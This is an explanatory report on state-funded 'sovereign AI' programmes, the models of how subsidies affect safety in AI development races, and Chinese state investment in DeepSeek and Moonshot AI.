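# State-funded AI programmes, international competition and safety standards

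## How governments pay for AI and what counts as a common safety standard

State-funded AI programmes use substantial public money to build AI models, computing capacity, datasets or companies. Most are recent. American and Chinese companies have developed nearly all of the leading models, and the two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power needed for this work, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an online index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Other governments have responded by spending. Their aims include protecting sensitive data, obtaining AI for their armed forces, creating jobs and growth, and having systems that handle their own languages properly. Many also fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off.

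People disagree about how this spending affects safety. Some think it starts a race to the bottom, in which each government or company lowers its safety effort because it expects its rivals to do the same. Others think public money can pay for testing and openness, and can come with conditions that private investors would not bother to impose. Checking either view requires knowing how the money reaches AI developers and what a lower or higher standard would look like in practice.

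### What "sovereign AI" means

Many governments describe this spending as investment in "sovereign AI", meaning AI capability that a state can run and govern without a foreign supplier's permission. The term has competing definitions, some of them from parties with a commercial interest. The Trump administration has argued that "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best in class technology". CNAS (2026) points out that this amounts to partnership with the United States. Jensen Huang, head of the American chip designer Nvidia, has urged governments since early 2024 to own the means of producing their AI. Christoph (2026) points out in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* that most of the chips they would need come from Nvidia.

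AI depends on shared research, long supply chains and worldwide stores of data, and Brookings (2026) concludes that no country can separate from them entirely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, prefers the term "partial sovereignty", meaning that a state controls some layers of the technology, perhaps its data and language models, and rents or imports the rest. Liu and Turobov (2026) stress in *AI supply chain country report* that neither hosting part of the supply chain nor being home to companies in it gives a government control by itself. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain but find only one on Swiss territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory.

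### Six ways to pay

The simplest way for a government to fund AI is a research grant, which gives a laboratory or company money for a stated piece of work. Grants from two agencies of South Korea's science ministry support A.X K1, a large Korean-language model from a consortium led by SK Telecom, but SK Telecom bought the chips itself.

Governments can also provide compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models run on) free or below cost. The United States does this for researchers through a pilot called the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, although most of what the pilot distributed in its early form was donated by companies such as Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Anthropic (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025, *The Global Rise of Public AI*). With a public supercomputer, the state also owns the machine and decides who may use it. France spent 25 million euros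 extending its national Adastra system in Montpellier with 112 processors from the American firm AMD. Academic and industrial researchers can apply for time on it.

An equity fund buys shares in companies. In 2024 Japan Investment Corporation, a state-backed fund, paid $6 billion for JSR, one of the few makers of the light-sensitive coatings that every advanced chip factory needs. Christoph doubts that Japan gained much from the purchase, since export law already let Tokyo restrict sales of those coatings abroad. By May 2026 the fund was reportedly considering a sale. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's accumulated wealth (often oil revenue) at home and abroad, works on a larger scale and may build nothing domestically. Kuwait's fund joined a consortium with BlackRock and Microsoft that aims to invest up to $100 billion in AI infrastructure worldwide, according to NYU DRI's *How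 Gulf Region Sovereign Wealth Funds Are Building Jensen Huang's AI Layer Cake*.

The last way governments pay for AI is procurement, in which the state is simply a customer. CNAS lists a budget of $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's government cloud. The cloud, which Oracle operates with more than 4,000 Nvidia processors, is meant to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate.

These instruments give a government different ways to influence safety. A grant-maker can withhold the next payment until a developer has run certain tests. The owner of a supercomputer can refuse a training run, a shareholder can press the board, and a buyer can require testing in the contract. They may not use these powers. Sitaraman and Parek warn that buying AI from outside makes a government dependent on a few firms and less able to understand the technology, which would presumably make it a poor judge of safety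 tests too. Christoph adds that this dependence often doesn't begin until after the purchase, when only the supplier's staff know how to operate the system.

The motive for the spending also matters. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop with experts from civil society, industry and universities, reports that sovereignty debates in many countries focus on dependence, market concentration and political subordination, and rarely on large shared dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks or biological weapons. The US order of June 2026 that cut foreign users off from an Anthropic model reinforced that focus.

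### How much, and on what

CNAS's index is the fullest count of these programmes. It includes projects with government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. The August 2026 update, which CNAS summarises in *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), covers 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024. The ten countries that appeared for the first time are all lower- or middle-income, and include Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay.

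Infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers accounts for 59 percent of the projects, models for 32 percent and datasets for 9 percent. Infrastructure's share is growing, reaching 80 percent of new projects in the first half of 2026. Only a few places, including India, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, have working programmes in all three categories, and 40 percent of the countries in the index back a single project.

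Disclosed investment is far more concentrated among countries than the projects are. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of it, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These shares are uncertain because the totals mix money that governments have announced, contracted, budgeted or spent, and the underlying documents often do not distinguish between them. A single very large announcement can therefore move a country up the ranking years before construction begins.

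More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies processors to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026, but this is weak evidence of independence because such projects can still use foreign technology. For example, CNAS lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, which SK Telecom trained on Nvidia chips. In CNAS's view, a government that builds its own data centre to avoid depending on American cloud companies shifts that dependence to another part of the AI supply chain.

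Most countries do not try to match frontier models, the most capable at a given time. They often adapt an open-weight model to local languages instead. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of such a model. Of the 25 projects that disclose a starting point, 14 used the Llama family from the American company Meta. About 40 percent of all model projects now train a model from scratch. Roughly two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

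*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) found that, in data to January 2026, 43 of 50 state-backed model projects had released their weights in some form or promised to. Releasing weights helps safety by letting outsiders examine a model closely, but the government that paid for the model cannot then recall it and has little practical means of stopping users from removing its safeguards.

The index leaves out the United States and China, where most of the world's AI money goes. For the United States, the natural comparison is private investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts this at $285.9 billion in 2025. The money for Abu Dhabi's whole government cloud equals about four and a half days of that investment, and the money for the French supercomputer extension equals less than an hour.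 The real gap is wider, because the figure covers financing for AI companies, such as venture capital and private equity, but excludes what the large technology companies spend on their own data centres. American public funding is also small by comparison, with Stanford HAI counting about $20.4 billion in federal grants, contracts and similar agreements over the twelve years to 2024.

Private AI investment in China was only $12.4 billion in 2025, but that figure excludes the state's "guidance funds", which invest for both profit and policy goals. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

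Government funding that is small by American standards can still dominate a national industry. Private investors put about $1.1 billion into Japanese AI companies in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates was not among the fifteen largest destinations for private investment. The state is therefore probably the most important AI investor in these two countries, which lead the CNAS ranking, and local developers would find it hard to avoid a condition attached to its money. The condition would have little direct effect on a company in California that does not depend on that funding.

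### Four kinds of standard

A common safety standard is an AI safety requirement, test or commitment that developers in more than one country accept or are held to. There are four kinds of standard, and one kind can become stricter while another becomes looser.

Binding laws impose duties and penalise those who breach them. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to disclose information about them, and to assess and reduce risks where a model could cause harm on a large scale. The Act counts as a common standard because it also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. A law that binds only domestic developers becomes a common standard when other countries adopt an equivalent. The number of laws passed is a poor measure of regulation because laws differ in what they require and of whom. American states passed 150 AI-related bills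 in 2025, but one of them, in Montana, limits the government's power to restrict the use of computing resources. Texas passed an AI act that year only after legislators had removed most of the duties on private companies, and Colorado postponed key parts of its law against algorithmic discrimination to mid-2026. California, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.

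Technical standards are documents, usually from a standards body, that set out how to test a system, measure a risk or organise a company's controls. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations manage AI. Standards have little force until a law, a customer or an auditor requires them. They are also vulnerable to the sovereignty movement in a way that law is not. If each country builds its own layers separately, CSET expects systems to work together badly and rules to diverge. A developer could then pass one country's test without showing anything that another country accepts.

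Company commitments are promises that developers make about their own conduct, such as those signed by companies from several countries at the Seoul summit in 2024. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but it is close to law because it guides developers in meeting legal duties. A company may shorten its tests without changing the wording of its commitment, or soften the wording and continue testing as before.

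Government testing means that public officials examine AI models directly, often through an AI safety institute, which tests models and develops testing methods. Britain set up the first such institute in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. Plenty of official testing is unrelated to safety. For example, a ministry may measure the performance of models it has funded by ranking how well they answer questions in the national language.

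| Kind of standard | Evidence of weakening | Evidence of strengthening |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Repeal, delay, narrower scope, exemptions for favoured companies, or a regulator that never opens a case | New duties, wider scope, penalties that regulators actually impose, similar laws elsewhere |
| Technical standards | Incompatible national versions, looser thresholds, companies certifying themselves | Laws or public buyers require the standard, outside auditors check it, countries accept each other's results |
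| Company commitments | A developer drops or dilutes a promise, misses its deadline, or releases a model before the promised tests | More developers sign, publish their results, and delay or change a model because of them |
| Government testing | Testers lose access, staff or independence, or turn from safety to performance | Testers see models before release, publish findings, and can hold up a release or a payment |

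Weakening a safety standard counts as a race to the bottom only if a government or company did it because of what a rival was doing, and the rival's state funding played some part. Colorado's legislators had a domestic reason, since they wanted more time to revise a law that was proving hard to put into practice. The American executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws comes closer, because its stated aim was to "enhance the United States' global AI dominance". Competition was an open motive for lighter rules in that case, but a general wish to stay ahead is not the same as a response to another government's subsidies.

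Safety work in a state programme counts in favour of public funding only if the developer would not have done it anyway, and a requirement raises the common standard only if it reaches developers outside that programme. The Stanford FSI memo discusses one possible way to extend requirements to other countries, in which the United States would guarantee them access to its best models in return for safety and security commitments. The memo expresses doubt that this would work, because many governments do not trust American assurances, some have little to bargain with, and commitments about catastrophic risk matter little to countries more worried about jobs and development.

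## When a subsidy makes AI development safer and when it does not

Most projects in national AI programmes build computing capacity, and some governments also pay part of a developer's computing bill. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) report in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that Beijing's city government has committed 100 million renminbi a year in computing subsidies to firms that offer large-model services, and that Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar schemes. They analyse the benefit to consumers but not safety.

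Cheaper compute could make AI safer by letting developers afford more testing, or more dangerous by letting them build more capable systems sooner. Researchers have studied this mostly with mathematical models, which simplify heavily but help identify which facts would settle the question.

### Cheaper compute for everyone

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model a race between developers who each buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the developers' total performance, so one that performs twice as well as its only rival has a two-in-three chance of winning. A disaster cancels the prize and imposes a cost on every developer. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, while in an alternative version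 only the winner can.

Two equations turn compute into performance and safety:

p = B × x^β

s = A × y^α ÷ p^θ

Here x is the compute that a developer uses for performance, and y is the compute it uses for safety. p is its performance, and s is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster (odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90 percent chance). A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. If both are 0.5, a developer has to quadruple the compute it uses for performance to double its performance.

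The remaining exponent, θ, represents the safety tax, which is the performance a developer gives up, or the extra cost it bears, to make a system safe. When θ is high, every gain in performance makes safety much harder to achieve, and when it is zero, performance makes no difference to safety. The exponent could be negative for products such as driverless cars, which few people would buy unless they were capable and safe.

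Suppose a government makes compute cheaper for every developer, and the developers are identical. Jensen and colleagues find that this lowers the chance of a safe outcome exactly when θ is greater than α/β. (The introduction to their paper words the condition the other way round, but the formal claim and its derivation support this version.) To see why, put the equation for performance into the equation for safety:

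s = (A ÷ B^θ) × y^α ÷ x^(θβ)

Multiplying both kinds of spending by c multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by c^(α − θβ). If θβ is larger than α, the exponent is negative and increasing both kinds of spending lowers the odds, because the more capable systems add more danger than the extra safety work removes.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1. A developer starts with odds of 9 to 1, and cheaper compute lets it double its spending on both safety and performance.

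| θ | Odds after doubling | Chance that one developer avoids disaster | Chance that two identical developers both avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 10.7 to 1 | 91.5% (up from 90%) | 83.6% (up from 81%) |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | About 6.4 to 1 | 86.4% (down from 90%) | 74.7% (down from 81%) |

This example holds the split between safety and performance fixed. In the full equilibrium, each developer also adjusts its spending to the new price and to what its rivals do. A developer could in principle keep its odds of a safe outcome from falling by changing the split, but with θ at 2 it would have to quadruple its safety compute every time it doubled its performance compute, and a rival that didn't do this would be more likely to win. Jensen and colleagues solved for the full equilibrium by computer and found the same threshold. They checked this and their other claims at many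 combinations of values, but did not prove them mathematically.

### Helping one developer

National programmes usually favour particular domestic developers. In the same model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of disaster as low as the funder likes. Its rivals can barely compete, so it no longer has to worry about performance and can use its subsidised compute for safety. This assumes that the developer only wants to win. A developer that also wanted the most capable system as soon as possible would keep spending on performance even after its rivals had stopped being a threat.

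If two developers pay the same price for compute and a subsidy then lowers it for one of them, safety at first declines as the subsidy grows, unless θ is fairly low. Safety recovers only when the subsidy is large enough to put the other developer out of contention. Jensen and colleagues therefore warn against judging moderate subsidies by the effects of extreme ones.

The effect of a subsidy on safety also depends on who receives it. Jensen and colleagues simulated a race in which one developer was twice as productive as the other and a subsidy halved the price of compute. When the safety tax was high, subsidising the weaker developer narrowed the gap and gave both more reason to cut corners, while subsidising the stronger one took some of the pressure off it. At the highest safety taxes, subsidising neither was safest. When the safety tax was low and either developer could cause a disaster,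 it was better to subsidise the weaker one, because a widening gap would have led the weaker developer to neglect safety.

In the model, funding whichever developer takes safety most seriously reliably avoids these problems only if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one, because it would sacrifice more safety than the other if it fell behind. This weakens the case for subsidising a national champion on the grounds that foreign companies are more reckless.

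The same concern about laggards arises in an older and simpler model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The teams also have a degree of "enmity", which is 0 if they don't mind who succeeds and 1 if they think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

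When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At the chosen level, the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. That chance rises to 90 percent if a subsidy helps the second team close half the gap. It drops to 50 percent if the gap stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.4.

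Some experimental evidence, however, suggests that helping a developer that is behind might relieve some of the pressure to develop unsafely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round. An Unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more, but increased that player's risk of a setback at the end. People who were behind chose Unsafe more often.

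This evidence is weak, though. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of their later analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). A more robust result was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. That supports the basic idea of a race to the bottom, at least among individuals playing a game, but it is little help in deciding who should get a subsidy.

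### More developers

A state programme may also create a developer that would not otherwise exist. In the model from Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams make disaster more likely when the teams know each other's capabilities. If enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, their formula gives a two-thirds chance of disaster with two teams and five-sixths with five. Extra teams do not have this effect when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

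*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that gets through this period sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize but has less time to learn how to make its systems safe.

| Situation in Gan's model | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
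|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three competing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The difference comes from how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Labs acting together would accept the delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is enough to compensate them for receiving their profits a month later. Each of three competing labs would require a cut of 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 points again compensate for the later profits, another 0.5 arise because a lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the other 7.5 arise because waiting gives its rivals a better chance at the prize.

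With N labs, the competitive threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Adding a lab raises the threshold even though it slightly lowers π.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the other values partly to reproduce them. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size. The table also assumes that, at any given pace, the number of labs does not affect the industry's total danger. When Gan instead assigns each lab a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, but total risk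 still rises in the cases he calculated.

A new developer could do less harm if it behaves differently from the others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. They also find that dividing the industry's resources among more companies raises risk, but that "cautious public entry" can improve matters in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago policy school where two of the three authors work, a public project that put safety ahead of speed could lead private competitors to be more careful.

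Their work also complicates the case against general subsidies. Giving every company more resources always speeds up development, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of companies. When there are only a few, they may use the money to do more safety work alongside capability research. Above a critical number of companies, the extra resources increase the risk. A compute subsidy could therefore be a mistake in an industry with ten developers even if it would be sensible in one with two.

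### Openness and information

Most state-backed model projects release their weights or promise to, and openness might weaken the incentive to race. Gan finds that if every lab published all its capability findings at once, labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to a danger they all shared.

Releasing weights falls well short of this. A lab normally releases them after it has finished training, which gives it a head start, and it can keep its methods private. Gan also leaves out that published findings reach foreign rivals, which is a serious omission for a government that pays for a national model to compete abroad.

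Information about capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, because a team that knows where it stands can work out how much safety it has to give up to win. On this view, public rankings of national models could increase the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two companies keep adjusting how fast they develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the most capable system gets ahead of that knowledge. Both companies race if the risk is low, and the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up if the risk is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build up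 a lead before its rival notices and responds.

The two results differ mainly because teams in the older model choose their safety level once, whereas companies in the newer one can react to each other. Real developers revise their plans constantly, so the newer model seems the better guide to whether governments should require developers to disclose their progress.

### Paying for safety itself

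A government can pay for safety directly or make its money conditional on safety work. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model developers who imitate whichever strategy has been most successful. If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast but carries a chance of about 33 to 78 percent of ruining the developer, everyone would be better off being careful, yet carelessness spreads anyway. Rewarding careful developers with extra speed can correct this in several scenarios, without the excessive loss of innovation that punishment sometimes causes. In the model, other careful developers slow themselves down to provide these rewards, but a government could fund them with public money instead.

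Developers can also recover the cost of some safety work from their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines companies that build products on someone else's model and bear costs when the model is unsafe. These companies will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the model's developer to invest more in safety. Subsidies increase that investment further and raise profits, but they require public funds. Audits and fines also increase it without extra public money, but they lower profits and may slow adoption. This reasoning applies better to faults that customers notice and pay for, such as unreliable answers, than to catastrophic risks, where most of the damage would fall on people who never bought the product.

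Safety spending loses part of its benefit when developers are racing. Gan considers a requirement that every lab devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent. Competing labs would raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, at the expense of customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the pace of the race unchanged.

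Even paying developers to warn others about dangers can backfire. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, points out that a lab can warn about a dangerous capability only after seeing evidence of it, so the warning also reveals something about the lab's progress. A competitor may respond by investing sooner. Subsidising warnings minimises the risk of an accident only when the lab itself would lose little from one, and even then only up to a limit.

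A funder could instead require developers to pledge to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge to the model from Armstrong and colleagues. Companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes losing less painful and so reduces the effective enmity between them. If everyone pledges half the prize and regards the donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.625, and the safety of the leader who is 0.2 ahead rises from 0.2 to 0.32. In the proposed version, the pledge takes effect only if all the competitors sign it, so one government could not achieve this by imposing the condition on its own developer.

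### When governments compete

Jensen and colleagues assume a single funder who wants to reduce the risk for everyone. In practice, several governments are paying, and each wants its own developers to do well. This undermines the model's most encouraging result, in which an enormous subsidy gives one developer a large enough lead to concentrate on safety. If another government matches the subsidy, compute becomes cheap for both developers and neither gets that lead. The outcome is then much like cheaper compute for everyone, which lowers safety when the safety tax is high.

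Governments can also compete through their rules. The jobs, tax revenue and military power that come from hosting a successful AI company go mostly to one country, while a catastrophe could harm all countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which a country would suffer the same catastrophe whether it or its rival caused it. The harm then cancels out when the country decides whether to move first, however large that harm is. The same holds with more than two players, including smaller states.

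Companies have an interest in encouraging the belief that countries must give up safety measures to stay competitive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects this belief. It describes a warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to places with little oversight, and similar warnings that founders will leave for the United States or Dubai. How much a company gains by moving probably depends on the rule. A restriction on training gives it a reason to build its data centre elsewhere, but a restriction on selling unsafe products doesn't, because the company would still have to comply to reach the same customers.

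The main reason to expect competition to make rules stricter is that companies want access to customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence on companies and governments elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes two versions of it. Foreign companies may voluntarily follow European rules outside Europe, perhaps because making one product is cheaper than making two, or other governments may adopt similar laws. The first can lead to the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a global company that already complies with the strictest rules has a reason to lobby for them elsewhere, since the cost of complying then becomes a barrier to its competitors.

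European rules will probably do little to raise standards for many national models. A developer whose only customers are ministries and businesses at home does not need to satisfy European regulators. Poorer countries may also choose rules mainly on cost, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* expects to matter more to them than the quality of the rights on offer. India and China promote their own approaches abroad as alternatives to Europe's, partly through digital infrastructure.

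A government that acts alone also achieves less. In Gan's model, if one of three competing labs slowed to the pace a common rule would set, the other two would slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

### Evidence from labour and environmental standards

Economists and political scientists have looked for races to the bottom in older industries, with mixed results. In *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) examined 135 countries over 17 years and found that labour standards in one country tended to move with those elsewhere, which they interpreted as competition for foreign investment. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, and strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

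Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) question this kind of evidence in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*. Standards that move together could be rising or falling, and earlier researchers had not separated the two. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested whether countries weakened workers' rights after their closest export competitors had done so, taking into account both what the competitors exported and how much. In data covering most of the world's states over nearly thirty years, they found no evidence of a race to the bottom.

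Their result applies to competition for exports, not investment. Governments that want to attract data centres and AI companies are competing for investment, so the situation that Davies and Vadlamannati studied is closer to AI, although their method is more open to doubt. Neither study justifies assuming that AI rules will weaken wherever countries compete. The older finding about enforcement does suggest examining both the text of AI laws and whether regulators actually investigate companies, especially when the state has a financial stake in those companies.

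Competition can also stop standards from rising without making them fall, an effect known as regulatory chill. The title of Porter's 1999 article on trade and pollution, cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes this as being "stuck at the bottom". Regulatory chill is hard to detect because it consists of rules that nobody passed. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi suggest looking for indirect signs. If countries improve their standards when their competitors do, then some countries may have failed to improve theirs because their competitors did not. Since most AI laws are new or still in draft, regulatory chill may be a more realistic danger for AI than repeal.

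### How well the models fit national programmes

In the model from Jensen and colleagues, developers can neither enter nor leave the race, but state money often creates a new developer or keeps a failing one in business. Support for failing developers weakens the case for an overwhelming subsidy, because a rival with no realistic chance of winning may carry on if its government keeps funding it.

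Entry could be too low as well as too high. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may release AI too early to gain an advantage, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experience. A subsidy for new developers would worsen the first problem and ease the second. Companies are more likely to rush when their technologies are closely related. Many national projects adapt the same few open-weight models, so they might be more prone to rushing than their separate ownership suggests.

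Jensen and colleagues also assume that developers can use compute to improve safety, though they acknowledge that there is far less research on this than on how performance grows with compute. They rely on results from some safety benchmarks, which are weak evidence of whether a developer could keep control of a much more capable system. Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that safety knowledge advances at its own pace whatever the companies do. If they are right, giving a developer more compute cannot improve its safety, although a government might still help by funding research that speeds up safety knowledge for everyone. In their model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain but never rules out a race.

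The biggest mismatch between these theoretical models and reality is that most national AI models are far behind the frontier. In the model from Jensen and colleagues, if the ratio of the leader's performance to a national developer's is 99 to 1 and β is 0.5, doubling the national developer's performance compute raises its chance of winning from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent, which the leader would hardly notice. In the version of the older model where capabilities are public, only the gap between the first and second teams affects the winner's safety, so funding the tenth-placed team has no effect on safety unless that team overtakes eight others.

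State money can affect the leading developers more if it goes to them directly. A sovereign wealth fund that buys shares in a frontier company, or a government-backed data centre that rents capacity to one, adds resources where the race is closest. A ministry can also create a small domestic race by funding several developers and dropping those with the lowest scores. A developer that fears losing its funding has the same reason to neglect safety as one that fears losing the global market, unless the ministry scores safety too.

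## China: state investment in DeepSeek and rules before release

State money influences an AI race most when it goes to a developer near the front. In 2026, state-backed investors bought into DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of China's leading developers. The Chinese government also decides which AI services the public may use, and it is drafting rules on which AI technology may leave the country.

### The two DeepSeek rounds

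DeepSeek took no outside money for almost three years. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had also founded. The company became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American reasoning models of the time.

In June 2026, DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round, worth about 51 billion yuan (more than $7 billion). Liang personally supplied about 20 billion, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a 60-billion-yuan state fund created in January 2025, added about 1 billion. This was much less than press coverage had suggested. In May, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) cited reports that the state's semiconductor fund was in talks to lead the round.

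The national fund got unusual terms, however. According to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026), which relays reporting by the American outlet The Information, the fund bought its shares in DeepSeek directly, kept its votes and could sell at any time. The other outside investors received a share of any profits but no votes, could not sell for five years and did not expect board seats.

A second round followed in October. DeepSeek had sought 50 billion yuan and raised about twice that. 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which also relays reporting from The Information, gives the state's share of each round.

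| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation of DeepSeek | More than $50 billion | About $92 billion |
| Share of the money from state investors | 2% | 27% |
| Contribution of the national AI fund | About 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |

State investors put roughly 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek in October, compared with 1 billion in June. Nearly all the increase came from state-owned companies, including the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and two large securities firms. Company records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) imply that China Mobile alone contributed about 8 billion yuan.

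This money gave the investors very little formal control. The October investors invested through a partnership that owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, and they have no votes, as 郑 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. A company that Liang controls holds 0.0001 percent of the partnership. The national fund does have votes from June, but its 1 billion yuan was only about 0.3 percent of DeepSeek's value at the time. If its votes are proportional to its shares, it cannot block anything Liang wants to do.

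DeepSeek plans to spend the October money on training, computing power and staff, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). It is also building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. Press accounts of the two rounds describe terms on voting, board seats and share sales, but mention no safety conditions.

The money will buy less compute than its size suggests. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and memory chips are scarce worldwide. During the four months of the second round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 processors rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan. That is more than five times the price in most countries, according to 凤凰网. If DeepSeek spent the state's entire October contribution on these servers, it would get about 1,500, or 12,000 processors. The same sum would buy more than 60,000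 processors elsewhere. Rising chip prices were one reason DeepSeek doubled the round, so part of the state's money offsets American controls rather than giving DeepSeek an advantage over American rivals.

### State investors and American capital

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had acquired state investors a few months earlier. Cheng reports that they included an AI fund owned by the city of Beijing, a fund under a Shanghai state investment group, and China Mobile. The investment arm of Meituan, a private food-delivery company, led that round. *Moonshot AI's Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion* (Lv, 2026) reports that private demand for shares was strong and that Moonshot raised more than $3.5 billion in July at a valuation of $35 billion. Given that demand, Moonshot could probably have found the money without the state.

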